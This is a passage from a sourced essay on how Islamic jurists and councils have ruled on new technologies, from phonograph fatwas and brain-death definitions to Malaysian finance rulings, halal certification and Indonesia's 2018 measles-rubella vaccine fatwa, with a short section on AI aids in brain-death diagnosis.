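The order of these rulings is disputed. *Of Fatwas and Phonographs* (Lavin, 2026) presents Sayyid Uthman's fatwa as a reply to the man in Singapore. Snouck Hurgronje, who was working in Batavia at the time and so was better placed to know, puts the Singapore objections after the first fatwa, as does *Written in Wax* (Witkam, 2018). In either order, the debate opened with permission, whether conditional or complete.

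Later readers made the episode sound more hostile than it was. In 1915 *The Moslem World*, a missionary journal, reported that Sayyid Uthman had quoted a hadith that every innovation leads to hellfire. Lavin shows that the quotation came from Hussein al-Jisr, a mufti in Tripoli, in present-day Lebanon, whose opinion Sayyid Uthman had published with his own. Al-Jisr worried that reciters would change an established art to suit a poor recording device, and was not attacking Western machines in general.

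None of this affected the trade much. Snouck Hurgronje reported that the travelling showman did good business, that many Javanese bought phonographs, and that only the especially pious avoided recordings of the Quran. In 1906 F. M. Prescott, the American president of the International Talking Machine Company, told a trade paper that Quran recordings were selling freely in Egypt, Arabia and Turkey.

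### Cairo and Mecca

In Cairo, Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, later Egypt's Grand Mufti, defended the phonograph in a 1906 pamphlet. He argued that it carried the reciter's real voice, so hearing a recording could count as worship. He answered the objection that a machine has no mind by saying that Moses had heard God's word from a burning tree.

The Meccan scholar Abdallah al-Zawawi wrote a more cautious fatwa in 1908, which Witkam has translated in full. He began with the presumption that things are permissible and compared a cylinder of Quranic recitation with a Quran on paper. Muslims already revered miniature Qurans that nobody could read without a magnifying glass, so he saw no difference in a cylinder that also needed an instrument. He concluded that people should treat the cylinder with respect and not touch it in a state of impurity. However, he did not require listeners to prostrate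 when a recording played the verses that call for prostration. Jurists did not require this when the reciter was asleep, because a sleeper has no intention to recite, and he held that this reasoning applied even more strongly to a machine.

Al-Zawawi held that the lawfulness of playing the Quran depended on the user's purpose. Someone who wanted to learn pronunciation deserved a reward, while someone who wanted amusement sinned. Because he observed that most people wanted amusement, he concluded that it was better to keep the Quran off the machine altogether. This is the reasoning of blocking the means, though he did not use the term.

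Three years later Muhammad Ali al-Maliki, the Maliki mufti in Mecca, forbade the phonograph outright. He had seen people stay up late over songs, recitations and live music, and had come across a machine in the street that could be heard eighty paces away. He compared the wooden box and its metal parts to the zither and the cymbals, which earlier jurists had condemned along with drinking and debauchery. Rulings in Mecca therefore grew stricter as the phonograph became more popular. According to Lavin, the Saudi state adopted these precedents after it invaded the Hejaz in 1924. Its agents smashed records and confiscated needles and instruments, driving underground the parties that al-Maliki's opinion had not stopped. The government did not formally relax its restrictions on music until 2016.

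### Rida's correspondents

Muslims who disliked a local ruling could also write to Rashid Rida, who answered readers' questions in *al-Manar*, his Cairo magazine, from 1903 until his death in 1935. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Most Influential Magazine in Muslim History?*, he published more than a thousand fatwas on matters including brimmed hats, gramophone records, cameras and lottery tickets. Some of the questions came from Java and Singapore, where many readers had tired of Sayyid Uthman and his ties to the Dutch.

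Rida tended to ask whether any text forbade a practice. In 1906 he told readers in Java that they could sing and play the *gambus*, a lute that Sayyid Uthman had condemned, unless they combined it with something sinful. In 1911 a man in Kazan, in Russia, asked him about learning to recite the Quran from records of Salama Hijazi. Rida approved of listening to the Quran on a phonograph but pointed out that Hijazi was a popular singer, not a reciter. Sayyid Uthman had worried that people would confuse the two.

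The telegraph raised a question of evidence because a witness normally testifies in person. Muslims begin the Ramadan fast when witnesses have seen the new moon, and readers wanted to know whether they could rely on a telegram reporting a sighting. Supporters of the telegraph compared it to the cannon shots and lamps that towns already used to announce the fast to nearby villages. Rida accepted telegraphed news from a trustworthy source. Official announcements by telegraph, and later by radio, became routine.

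Photography was a harder case because several hadith condemn makers of images. Rida connected the prohibition with idolatry and allowed pictures that served a real need, such as in medicine or policing. Al-Muti'i again compared the camera to a mirror, arguing that it only fixes a reflection already there, whereas a painter imitates God's creation. Leading Saudi scholars rejected that distinction and classed photographs with other forbidden images. They later allowed photographs for identity documents as a necessity but kept the general prohibition, so this case does partly fit the usual story.

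Consumer demand explains which questions reached a mufti, and which mufti received them, better than it explains how he ruled. Halevi (2019), in *Modern Things on Trial*, calls Rida's rulings "laissez-faire fatwas" and argues more broadly that consumers' demand for goods drove them. The letters show that demand clearly, but al-Maliki saw the same demand in Mecca and forbade what people were buying.

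### Telegraph, radio and television in Saudi Arabia

The strongest resistance came from the Ikhwan, the tribal fighters who had helped King Abdulaziz conquer much of Arabia. They objected to the telegraph, among other novelties, and some believed that wireless worked by sorcery. The king referred their complaints to the scholars of Riyadh, who answered in February 1927. The scholars sided with the Ikhwan on several points but declined to rule on the telegraph, because they did not know what it really was and had found no earlier opinion on it.

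That was enough for the king, who kept his wireless stations. After defeating the Ikhwan's rebellion in 1929, he extended the network, which he needed to govern a large country. In a story often told, he persuaded doubters by having someone recite the Quran over the line, to show that the machine was not the work of a devil, who could not carry God's words. Whether or not it happened, the argument was about fact rather than law, since everyone agreed that sorcery was forbidden and disagreed only about whether the machine used it.

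Radio and television followed a similar course. The Saudi government began regular radio broadcasts in 1949 and television in 1965, and gave religious programmes a prominent place in both. Opponents of television included a nephew of King Faisal, Khalid ibn Musaid, whom police shot dead during a protest in 1965. Senior scholars later answered listeners' questions on the radio. Opposition to broadcasting did give way to use, and this is the example people usually have in mind when they say that jurists forbid first and permit later. But the scholars had never prohibited the telegraph, so they had no ruling to reverse, and the state's interest settled the matter.

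### Prayer behind a broadcast

Once mosques could broadcast prayers live, jurists had to decide whether a worshipper listening at home could pray behind the imam. Al-Zawawi had pointed out that a recording has no intention, but in a live broadcast a real imam is praying. The Moroccan scholar Ahmad al-Ghumari, who died in 1960, wrote a treatise defending Friday prayer at home behind the radio, but most jurists disagreed.

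The International Islamic Fiqh Academy sided with the majority at its session in Jeddah in February 2023. Its *Resolution No. 243* (2023) requires the imam and the congregation to share a time and a place, "either physically or in judgment". Worshippers must also be able to see the imam, or someone who can see him, and to hear him directly for at least part of the prayer. Following the imam by telephone, radio or television does not meet these conditions, however near the worshipper is. The Academy also objected on practical grounds that people would neglect the mosques and the community would weaken.

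The practical reason is a prediction about behaviour that better evidence could in principle overturn, but the requirement of a shared place does not depend on how people behave. The presumption of permissibility does not support an exception either, because it does not extend to worship. The Academy recorded that it had considered videoconferencing and the closure of mosques during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it still made no exception. Classical law gives it a fair answer to the argument from necessity, because a Muslim who cannot reach a mosque may pray at home and replace the Friday prayer with the ordinary noon prayer, so no duty depends on the broadcast. When the Academy ruled on AI in 2025, it listed this resolution among those it had reviewed.

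## Rulings on IVF, brain death, transplants and cloning

The first modern medical rulings, like those on the phonograph, came from individual scholars. Ahmad (2026) recounts in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* that, from 1959, the Grand Muftis of Egypt and Tunisia permitted blood transfusion as a necessity, although the Quran forbids consuming blood. A mufti could understand transfusion without much help, but ventilators and embryos in laboratory dishes were harder, and by the early 1980s jurists had begun to meet doctors regularly to rule on them.

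The debate over the maximum length of pregnancy shows why jurists needed medical advice. They had to set a limit to decide whether a man was the father of a child born after he had died or divorced the mother. Hanafis set it at two years and other schools at up to five or more. Some jurists cited the physician Avicenna, who had heard of a four-year pregnancy that produced a baby with teeth. At a seminar in Kuwait, the Jordanian scholar Umar al-Ashqar reviewed opinions that ran to seven years or more, without mentioning any medical evidence. A gynaecologist, Nabiha al-Jayyar, told the same meeting that pregnancies of more than 42 weeks hardly ever produce a living child. The seminar recommended a limit of 330 days. *Biomedical Scientists as Co-Muftis* (Ghaly, 2015) describes how al-Ashqar later rewrote his paper and called the older view a mistake.

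Three bodies have done most of this work. The Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences, founded in 1984, organised the Kuwait seminars and deals only with medicine. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah and a fiqh council in Mecca consider medical questions among many others. The Mecca council belongs to the Muslim World League, a Saudi-backed missionary organisation.

### How the councils used their doctors

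The Academy commissions papers from jurists and doctors, hears the doctors explain the medicine, debates, and then adopts a resolution, sometimes over more than one session. In December 1985 it postponed rulings on IVF and life support. *Test-Tube Babies (In-Vitro Fertilization)* (1985) asked the Academy's president, Bakr Abu Zayd, for a study of the legal and medical sides, to reach members at least three months before their next meeting. *Life-Support Equipment* (1985) told the secretariat to summarise the Kuwait organisation's research before the Academy ruled. The Academy adopted both rulings in Amman in October 1986.

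Doctors could overturn a ruling by correcting the facts behind it. In 1989 another Jordanian scholar, Muhammad al-Ashqar, argued that a man could receive a transplanted testicle and be the lawful father of children conceived afterwards. He reasoned that the recipient's brain now controlled the organ, so the sperm was the recipient's too. About ten doctors explained to him that the sperm would always come from the donor's cells. He withdrew his opinion in a postscript, and the Academy adopted the opposite rule in March 1990, although the legal principle that a child's lineage must not be confused had not changed.

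The doctors went beyond supplying facts and often chose the questions. The gynaecologist Hassan Hathout persuaded a reluctant Yusuf al-Qaradawi, one of the best-known Sunni jurists of the time, to consider human milk banks. At a 1985 seminar on the beginning and end of life, a neurologist reinterpreted a hadith to put the arrival of the soul at 84 days of pregnancy instead of the usual 120. A Yemeni scholar asked the doctors to leave scripture to the jurists. An Egyptian physician replied that a Muslim doctor has a right to examine a ruling and its evidence. Doctors held half of the ten seats on the drafting committee, and al-Qaradawi complained that two of them had spent three days trying to force their opinion on the scholars.

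Ghaly calls these doctors "co-muftis". Nearly all who attended regularly were practising Muslims with postgraduate training in Europe or America, both of which gave them credibility with the jurists, but the councils never published criteria for choosing them. In a later essay for Contending Modernities, *Muslim Jurists’ Contribution to Islamic Bioethics*, he adds that medical information often carries value judgments, so a council cannot simply take facts from the doctors and norms from the jurists.

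### Test-tube babies

The Academy's resolution *Test-Tube Babies (In Vitro Fertilization)* (1986) rules on each of seven methods, which differ mainly in who provides the sperm, the egg and the womb.

| Sperm | Egg | Womb | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | Another woman | Wife | Barred |
| Another man | Wife | Wife | Barred |
| Husband | Wife | A volunteer | Barred |
| Another man | Another woman | Wife | Barred |
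| Husband | Wife | Husband's other wife | Barred |
| Husband | Wife | Same wife | Allowed |
| Husband, by injection into the womb | Wife | Same wife | Allowed |

The Academy gave "confusion of parenthoods" and loss of motherhood as its main reasons for its prohibitions. It did not object to laboratory fertilization itself. It applied the principle even to the case of a second wife, where both women are married to the father and his paternity is certain, because the child would have one mother by descent and another by birth. The two permitted methods may be used only in case of necessity and with precautions.

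The ruling left some practical problems unsolved. IVF often produces more embryos than a doctor implants, and the Academy addressed the extra embryos in *Excess Fertilized Eggs* (1990), after a joint symposium in Kuwait.

Patients seem to have taken such rulings seriously. Beliefnet's *The Islamically Correct Test Tube Baby* (2004) reports that the anthropologist Marcia Inhorn found that Sunni and Shia couples in the Middle East wanted to conceive in what she called a "religiously correct fashion". Shia rulings can differ from Sunni ones. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, permitted donor eggs and sperm in the late 1990s.

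In 1979, Indonesia's MUI had already reached much the same position as the Academy, including the bar on using a second wife's womb. Indonesia's 2009 health law then limited IVF to married couples and required doctors to implant the embryo in the wife who had produced the egg. The law closely matches MUI's position, but Italy had also banned donor eggs, donor sperm and surrogacy in 2004, without relying on a fatwa. Only the drafting history of the Indonesian law could show how much MUI's opinion influenced it.

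### What a brain-death test proves

Jurists had long treated the end of breathing and heartbeat as the signs that the soul had left the body, but ventilators could keep both going after the brain had stopped working. The problem was pressing in the Gulf. *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation* (Grundmann, 2004) reports that accidental deaths there rose by 250 per cent between 1971 and 1976, and that about half of the dead had severe brainstem injuries. Kuwait's religious affairs ministry agreed in 1981 that doctors could switch off the ventilator after brain death, but withdrew that opinion three years later because it was no longer sure how reliable the diagnosis was.

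The jurists who met in Amman in 1986 had similar doubts. Some suspected that doctors might diagnose death carelessly to get organs. Others recalled the Companions of the Cave, the sleepers in the Quran who woke after centuries, and asked whether an apparently dead patient might revive. The doctors insisted that the diagnosis was exact and final and that a brain breaks down very quickly once it has died, and a majority of the jurists accepted this.

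Under the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's resolution *Life-Support Equipment* (1986), a person is dead, with all the legal consequences, if doctors confirm either that the heart and breathing have stopped irreversibly or that all brain activity has. For brain activity, the Arabic text also requires that the brain has begun to decompose. Most hospitals use bedside tests that check for coma, missing reflexes and failure to breathe, but not decomposition, so they do not test for everything the resolution literally requires.

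The Mecca council considered the question in October 1987. Its decision, given in *الإباحة والضرورة*, records that members had read the Academy's resolution and heard from the Saudi health ministry and specialist doctors. The council allowed doctors to remove the ventilator once three specialists had found that the brain had irreversibly stopped working. But it held that the patient was not legally dead until heartbeat and breathing had also stopped completely after the machines were removed.

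Both councils therefore trusted the test to show that the patient would not recover, but they disagreed about whether it also showed that he had died. Suppose a man's brain stops on Monday, his son dies in an accident on Tuesday, and the man's heart stops on Wednesday. Under the Academy's rule the son outlived his father and inherits, so his share passes to his own heirs. Under the Mecca rule the son died first and inherits nothing. The difference matters even more for transplants, because a surgeon who waits for the heart to stop has usually lost the chance to transplant it.

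Critics of the brain-death standard rely on the maxim that doubt does not remove certainty: the patient was certainly alive, so he stays alive in law until there is equally certain proof of death. *The moral code in Islam and organ donation in Western countries* reports that a speaker named Kasule used this argument at a seminar of doctors and jurists in Riyadh in 2012 and added that the criteria for brain death varied between countries and institutions. Supporters answer that a heartbeat kept up by a machine is poor evidence of life. Tunisia's former mufti, Mukhtar al-Sallami, told the Academy that jurists should keep revising their understanding of dying as knowledge advanced. The Academy's position seems more workable for hospitals, but it depends on treating the brain as the organ that determines whether a person is alive, which no scan, however advanced, can prove.

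In a 1989 paper, Abu Zayd, still the Academy's president, also relied on bad information to argue that brain death could not be real death. He reasoned that babies born with anencephaly, a condition whose Arabic name means "without a brain", can live for days. Doctors pointed out that these babies lack the upper part of the brain but have a working brainstem.

### Organs in law and in hospitals

The Academy again ruled case by case on transplants in *A Human receiving the Organs of another Human, Dead or Alive* (1988). A legally competent living donor may give tissue that renews itself, such as blood or skin. Nobody may take a living person's heart, or both corneas, since that would leave the donor blind. Surgeons may use a dead person's organ if it keeps the recipient alive or restores a primary function, and if the deceased or the heirs consented. The authorities may consent if the body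 is unidentified or there are no heirs. Selling organs is forbidden in all circumstances, but the Academy left open whether a recipient could offer a gift in thanks. It postponed cases it had not covered to the next session. A follow-up by the International Islamic Fiqh Academy forbade abortion to obtain organs.

Saudi Arabia went furthest in practice. It set up a national transplant centre in 1985, and in 1995 surgeons there transplanted 274 organs from brain-dead patients, according to Grundmann. *Towards a better understanding between non-Muslim primary care clinicians and Muslim patients* reports that the total had passed 3,600 by the end of 2008. Saudi Arabia's senior scholars had permitted donation from living and dead donors in 1982. But in 1996 they held that a person is dead only when the heart has stopped, MEMRI (2016) reports. The health ministry nevertheless treats brain death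 as death and requires two consultants to diagnose it, according to *Awareness Level Regarding Brain Death and the Acceptance of Organ Donation*.

Saudi hospitals thus followed the Academy's more permissive ruling rather than the Mecca council or the scholars appointed by the king. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers*, a critical account, says that transplant doctors largely ignored the Mecca decision. A 2021 royal decree gave organ donation a basis in statute. Weeks later, the Council of Senior Scholars praised the king and crown prince for registering as donors, according to Saudi Gazette's *Organ donation a good deed, says Council of Senior Scholars* (2021). The Saudi Center for Organ Transplantation's *Directory and Procedures for Organ Donation and Transplantation* (2024) presents the centre's current rules as fully in line with Islamic principles.

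Elsewhere in the Gulf, organisation mattered at least as much as doctrine. Kuwait and Oman exchanged organs and information with the Saudi centre. The Emirati transplant programme stalled, partly because hospitals had recruited surgeons trained in different methods. Until the mid-1990s many patients travelled to India, where they obtained organs through the organ trade. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2023 Concerning Donation and Transplantation* (2023) now defines death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or brain function. This definition looks similar to the Academy's resolution, but even closer to the model law that American states have used since 1981, which also offers those two alternatives and refers doctors to medical standards. The Emirati law omits the resolution's reference to the brain decomposing.

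Malaysia's national fatwa conference permitted the transplant of eyes and hearts from the dead in 1970, and parliament passed the Human Tissues Act in 1974. The Act does not define death, so doctors follow professional guidelines on brain death. Indonesia's 2009 health law accepted proof of brainstem death as an alternative to the end of heartbeat and breathing, but its surgeons have relied almost entirely on living donors. Even where rulings and laws permit transplants from the dead, hospitals still need donors and intensive-care beds.

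### Cloning before there were clones

In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many jurists dislike ruling on hypothetical cases, so Hathout wrote a paper to persuade them that human cloning deserved their time. The Kuwait organisation held a symposium in Casablanca in June, and the Academy adopted *Human Cloning* (1997) at a session that ended on 3 July.

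The Academy prohibited cloning a person, whether by splitting an embryo or by moving the nucleus of a cell into an emptied egg. It also barred any third party's egg, sperm, womb or cells from a couple's reproduction, which extended the IVF ruling to the new technique. It allowed scientists to clone microbes, plants and animals where this served the public interest. It called on Muslim states to pass laws preventing foreign laboratories from using their countries as testing grounds. It also asked to be told if anyone broke the rule, presumably because a cloned child would still need a legal parentage.

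### AI at the bedside

Ahmad asks how software that interprets brain activity affects the brain-death rulings. Researchers have trained machine-learning systems on recordings of brain activity to find signs of awareness in patients who cannot respond. In some studies, up to a quarter of patients whom doctors had classed as unresponsive showed hidden awareness. Ahmad acknowledges that these patients are not brain-dead, but he writes that researchers increasingly evaluate such systems as an extra check in brain-death diagnosis.

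His example is a system that reports an 87 per cent probability of irreversible loss and a 13 per cent probability of some remaining activity. Before such systems, a doctor might have had a vague doubt and relied on professional judgment. The system records that doubt as a number, and under Islamic law jurists must resolve doubt about a life in favour of protecting it. Under the Academy's rule, this could stop a doctor from declaring death at all. The Mecca council's definition of death would still apply, because it depends on the heart, but the three specialists would find it harder to approve removing the ventilator.

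Ahmad's best precedent is DNA testing. In 2002 the Mecca council called DNA results certain or nearly so, but let them support, not replace, the traditional proofs of paternity. He suggests that an AI score might likewise count as supporting evidence.

He also argues that Islamic ethics requires every morally significant act to be traceable to an accountable person. He is writing about software that predicts what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and he worries that its recommendations hide who made the decision. His only support for this principle is an earlier paper of his own. Still, the principle fits the resolutions, which let doctors use any equipment but require human specialists to declare the result. It is less useful for deciding who pays for a mistake, since classical jurists could impose compensation on a child who had committed no sin.

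Ahmad's claim that no Islamic scholarly body has a mechanism for continuing engagement with fast-changing AI is harder to assess. If it means that councils rule on a subject once and never revisit it, their record contradicts it. The Academy returned to embryos and organs within four years of its first rulings, and in *Consent for Emergency Surgeries* (2009) it revisited resolutions from 1992 and 2007. Jordan's Iftaa' Board adopted the Academy's view of brain death in 1988 and re-examined it after a later medical conference. The cloning resolution committed the Academy and the Kuwait organisation to monitor "any new discovery in this field" together and to hold further meetings.

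That commitment is close to the standing technical committees Ahmad wants, but it concerned cloning and promised monitoring without a timetable for review. Ahmad's criticism of the Academy's pace holds. The Academy met about once every nineteen months between its second session in 1985 and its 25th in 2023. It ruled on cloning within months of the news about Dolly, but banning something nobody has done is easier than setting conditions for an AI system that hospitals already use and developers keep changing.

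Jurists can reuse much of the medical method for AI. They can have specialists correct their understanding of a system before they rule, and they can divide a technology into cases, as the Academy did with IVF, instead of approving or banning it as a whole. They should also expect specialists to have their own interests. Jurists in Amman worried about doctors who wanted organs, and many AI experts work for companies that sell the systems under review.

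The medical rulings also relied on conditions that do not hold for AI. Doctors still look for broadly the same signs of brain death that they described in 1986, whereas a developer can replace an AI model several times between two sessions of the Academy. When the Academy left the final finding to doctors, states had already determined who was a doctor through medical schools, licences and the power to strike doctors off. Few states license the people who build or operate AI systems in that way, so a council that wrote "confirmed by specialists" into an AI ruling would first have to specify who those specialists were.

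## What force rulings have had: finance, halal goods, vaccines and cryptocurrency

Malaysia's parliament has required judges to follow the central bank's Shariah Advisory Council on questions of Islamic finance. The bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, set up the council in 1997 to decide whether financial products comply with Islamic law. Under the previous central bank statute, the council's answers bound arbitrators, but judges only had to take them into account.

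Three sections of the Central Bank of Malaysia Act 2009, reproduced by Mondaq, changed that. Section 56 requires a court facing a question of Islamic law in a finance case to either consider the council's published rulings or refer the question to the council. Section 57 makes the answer to a referred question binding on the court. Section 58 puts the council above the committee of scholars that each Islamic bank must have.

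Banks also have reason to follow the council's rulings when nobody sues. Under the Islamic Financial Services Act 2013, doing so counts as complying with Islamic law, and failing to comply can bring up to eight years in prison, a fine of up to 25 million ringgit, or both. Bank Negara Malaysia's *Shariah Governance Framework* (2010) describes the council and the bank committees as two tiers, but some scholars work on both. Abdullah, Shaharuddin and colleagues interviewed ten committee members for *AI applications for fiqh rulings in Islamic Banks* (2024), and three of them also sat on two national councils.

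### Five judges to four

The 2009 Act survived a constitutional challenge by one vote. The challenge arose from a dispute over ships that Kuwait Finance House had bought and leased to JRI Resources, a Malaysian shipping company. JRI fell behind on its payments, and in 2013 the bank sued for about 119 million ringgit. JRI blamed the cost of maintaining the ships, which a clause in the lease required it to pay.

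That clause raised a question of fiqh. A lessor earns rent because he owns the asset and bears the risks of owning it, in line with the maxim that profit follows responsibility. If the customer pays the owner's costs as well as the rent, the lease begins to look like a loan at interest, which Islamic law forbids. The Court of Appeal set aside the early judgment in the bank's favour and told the High Court to consult the council. According to Koh (2019), the council answered that the parties could agree that JRI would bear the maintenance costs, much as it already let owners delegate maintenance and deduct the cost when the customer bought the asset. The council left the court to apply this answer to the facts.

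JRI then argued that Parliament had handed the work of judges to the council. In April 2019 five of the Federal Court's nine judges disagreed, holding that the council only ascertains Islamic law, while the court decides what each party owes. They held that Parliament could give the council this role because the federal constitution lets it legislate on banking and on the "ascertainment of Islamic law" for federal purposes, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Federal Court of Malaysia affirms constitutionality and binding legal effect of rulings* (2019) explains.

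The majority also thought civil judges were poorly equipped to choose between experts who followed different schools. One who tried, a High Court judge, held in 2008 that Malaysian banks' profit under a common form of home finance was unlawful, and the Court of Appeal reversed him the next year. A director of the Islamic banks' association told The Edge Malaysia (2019) that without a single authority, customers who defaulted could exploit the scholars' disagreements.

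Chief Justice Richard Malanjum led the four dissenters. He called it "a complete mockery" for Parliament to delegate judicial power to a branch of the executive, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Findings on Islamic finance binding on civil courts, rules Federal Court* (2019). He also thought there were other ways to achieve certainty.

The majority's distinction works when Islamic law is only one issue among several. In JRI's case, a judge still had to decide whether the company had agreed to the clause, whether it had defaulted and how much it owed. But if a customer's only defence is that the contract breaks Islamic law, the council's ruling decides who wins, and the dissenters' objection is hard to answer. The case note *The Constitutionality of sections 56 and 57 of the Central Bank* describes the majority as treating the council as an expert witness. That comparison does not help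 much, because a judge may reject an ordinary expert's evidence. Halal Times' *Federal Court decides Bank Negara council supercedes civil court on Shariah matters* reports that Justice Mohd Zawawi Salleh, who wrote for the majority, also called the rulings "collective ijtihad". That description fits better, since the council chooses among juristic opinions and its choice is final.

### Indonesian banks and halal labels

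Indonesia gave its scholars a comparable role in finance, but their fatwas do not bind banks directly. The Islamic Banking Law of 2008 requires Islamic banks to follow sharia principles as set out in MUI's fatwas, and directs the central bank to put those principles into regulations. MUI's National Sharia Board drafts the fatwas, including one from 2000 on *murabaha*, in which a bank buys a house or car and resells it to the customer at a disclosed mark-up. The Financial Services Authority, which took over banking supervision at the end of 2013, now writes the regulations. A regulator can delay adopting a fatwa or adopt only part of it, and banks answer to the regulator.

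MUI's halal certificates had force before any law required them. In late 2000 MUI found that the Indonesian subsidiary of Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, had used a pig-derived enzyme in making monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer. President Abdurrahman Wahid, a religious scholar, said publicly that the product was halal. The company still withdrew it from shops, replaced the ingredient and regained its certificate within a few months. MUI's finding had force without the president's agreement because customers cared about the label and the company could change its recipe.

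Law No. 33 of 2014 made halal certification compulsory for products sold in Indonesia. Companies may still sell pork and alcohol but must label them as non-halal. A state agency, BPJPH, receives applications, an inspection body checks ingredients and processes, MUI decides whether the product is halal, and BPJPH then issues the certificate. Larger food companies had until October 2024 to comply, small food producers and cosmetics makers had until October 2026, and most medicines have longer.

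The state thus made a voluntary ruling a condition of trade, and it could also take some of the work away from MUI. Amendments from 2020 onwards gave MUI only days to decide. Later amendments created a fatwa committee under the religious affairs ministry, which rules in MUI's place when it misses the deadline and also rules on small producers who declare their own goods halal.

Certification suits products whose ingredients an inspector can trace. Proposals to certify AI systems as Sharia-compliant borrow this model, although a chatbot's future outputs are harder to predict than the source of gelatine is to trace. Medicines pose a different difficulty, because patients may have no halal alternative. Indonesia's implementing rules therefore let companies sell medicines and vaccines with non-halal ingredients until halal ones exist, provided they disclose the source. MUI had used the same reasoning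 about a vaccine in 2018, though that does not show that the drafters borrowed it.

### A vaccine both forbidden and permitted

In 2017 Indonesia began vaccinating children against measles and rubella with a vaccine made by the Serum Institute of India. Rubella is usually mild in children but can leave a baby deaf or blind if the mother catches it while pregnant. The first phase covered Java. The health ministry (Kementerian Kesehatan RI, 2017) reported that 35.1 million children received the vaccine, which met the target in full. The second phase began in August 2018 in the 28 provinces outside Java, where the ministry again aimed for 95 per cent coverage.

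By then many people were asking why the vaccine had no halal certificate. The health minister met MUI's leaders on 3 August. A week later the ministry announced that the campaign would continue while it helped to speed up certification, which required tracing the origin of the ingredients (Kementerian Kesehatan RI, 2018).

MUI issued Fatwa No. 33 on 20 August, ruling that the vaccine was forbidden because the manufacturer used pig-derived material, but that Muslims could still use it. The Jakarta Post's *MR vaccine contains haram substance but Muslims may use it* (2018) gives MUI's three grounds for allowing it: necessity, the lack of a halal vaccine, and trustworthy experts' explanation of the danger of leaving children unvaccinated. The permission would end once a halal vaccine became available.

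MUI applied the principle of necessity in an orthodox way when it found the vaccine forbidden but permitted its use. The ruling was risky as public communication, because a parent could remember one part without the other. *Of Germs and God* (Rosyada, 2020) found that parents who refused the vaccine cited MUI's authority when calling it forbidden but rejected MUI's permission to use it.

On 24 September, six days before the campaign was due to end, Kementerian Kesehatan RI (2018) published the two highest provincial figures and ten below the national average.

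| Province | Children vaccinated (target 95%) |
|---|---|
| West Papua | 91.83% |
| Bali | 87.47% |
| South Sumatra | 50.76% |
| North Kalimantan | 49.51% |
| Riau Islands | 43.31% |
| Bangka Belitung | 40.64% |
| North Sumatra | 39.50% |
| South Kalimantan | 38.61% |
| West Nusa Tenggara | 37.47% |
| West Sumatra | 27.30% |
| Riau | 26.70% |
| Aceh | 4.94% |

Most people in Bali are Hindu and most in West Papua are Christian, while all ten of the lower provinces have Muslim majorities. The figures are rough. Aceh's had been higher about a week earlier, at 7.01 per cent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi campaigns for MR vaccine amid low coverage* (2018). A running total should not fall, so the ministry may have corrected its count of vaccinated or eligible children. Many provinces also caught up somewhat after September. North Sumatra had reached 52.18 per cent by mid-October, according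 to Dinas Kesehatan Sumatera Utara's *Cakupan Imunisasi MR Provinsi Sumatera Utara per 16 Oktober 2018*. The 2018 campaign finally reached 73 per cent, according to The Communication Initiative's summary of a later study.

### How much of the shortfall came from the fatwa

*Indonesian fatwa causes immunization rates to drop* (Rochmyaningsih, 2018), a news report in *Science*, blamed the ruling for the drop in immunization, and there is evidence for that view. The 2017 phase had met its target with vaccine from the same country, when there was no ruling on it. After the fatwa, some officials stopped vaccinating without waiting for parents to refuse. *MUI edict hinders MR immunization drive in Pekanbaru, Riau Islands* (Fadli and Harahap, 2018) reported that a local health agency halted its campaign because of the edict. *Ending measles, rubella by 2020* (The Jakarta Post, 2018) found that some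 MUI branches would not follow the ruling, though MUI's rules obliged them to.

The fatwa alone is harder to blame because parents were already refusing the vaccine when the government lobbied MUI for a ruling to permit it, according to *When religion prevails*, a study of news coverage. Vaccination coverage might have been even lower if the fatwa had not permitted the vaccine. Java also differs from the outer islands in its clinics, politics and distances, so comparing 2017 with 2018 does not isolate the ruling's effect.

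Aceh is the most extreme case and the hardest to attribute to MUI. The province has its own sharia laws and had unusually low measles coverage before 2018. *It was tidak cocok (incompatible)* (2025), an ethnography of the provincial capital, describes fears of pork contamination, which the provincial government supported by suspending the campaign. Parents called the vaccine *tidak cocok*, a phrase also used about a case of vaccine allergy. The Jakarta Post's *Aceh MUI fully supports MR immunization* (2018) reported on 27 September that Aceh's MUI branch had come to fully support immunization, but by then the campaign was nearly over and only 76,461 of about 1.5 million children had received the vaccine.

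Before the controversy, being Muslim did not by itself predict a missed measles vaccine. *Religion and Measles Vaccination in Indonesia, 1991-2017* (Harapan, Shields and colleagues, 2021) analysed seven national surveys covering 23,106 children. Measles coverage in 2017 was 79 per cent among both Muslims and non-Muslims, although the researchers had to estimate religion statistically for the last two surveys.

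Routine vaccination seems to have suffered much less than the campaign. Higashikata (2023), in *Covid-19 vaccine hesitancy in Indonesia*, finds that the average regional measles-rubella vaccination rate was only one percentage point lower in 2019 than in 2017, though rates varied more between regions. CDC's *Progress Toward Measles and Rubella Elimination* reports that routine first-dose coverage then fell from 88 per cent in 2019 to 72 per cent in 2021, and links the drop to the pandemic.

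Murphy, Indah and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the influence of religious and safety concerns on childhood measles*, tried to measure religious worry directly. In 2022 they surveyed 899 parents in and around Aceh's capital. For each concern they calculated a population-attributable fraction, which estimates the share of non-vaccination that would disappear if nobody had the concern, assuming the concern causes non-vaccination. The formula is *p*(PR − 1)/PR, where *p* is the share of unvaccinated children whose parents had the concern, and PR is the rate of non-vaccination among children of parents with the concern divided by the rate among other children. For example, if *p* were three quarters and PR were 2, the fraction would be 0.75 × 1/2, or 37.5 per cent.

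For the measles-rubella vaccine, the fractions were 36 per cent for religious concerns and 35 per cent for fear of side effects. For a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and three other infections, they were 28 and 42 per cent. The margins of error are wide, and the percentages cannot be added together because many parents had both concerns. Religious concerns clearly mattered, but they also affected the combined vaccine, which Fatwa No. 33 did not cover. The fatwa may have spread distrust to other vaccines, or the distrust may have come from elsewhere. It is not possible to determine which from a single survey taken four years later.

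Most plausibly, the ruling gave people who already had doubts an authority to quote, and did most damage where local officials or clerics repeated only its first half. The size of the effect is still unknown. Estimating it would take weekly figures for each district before and after 20 August, and a record of what each local government did.

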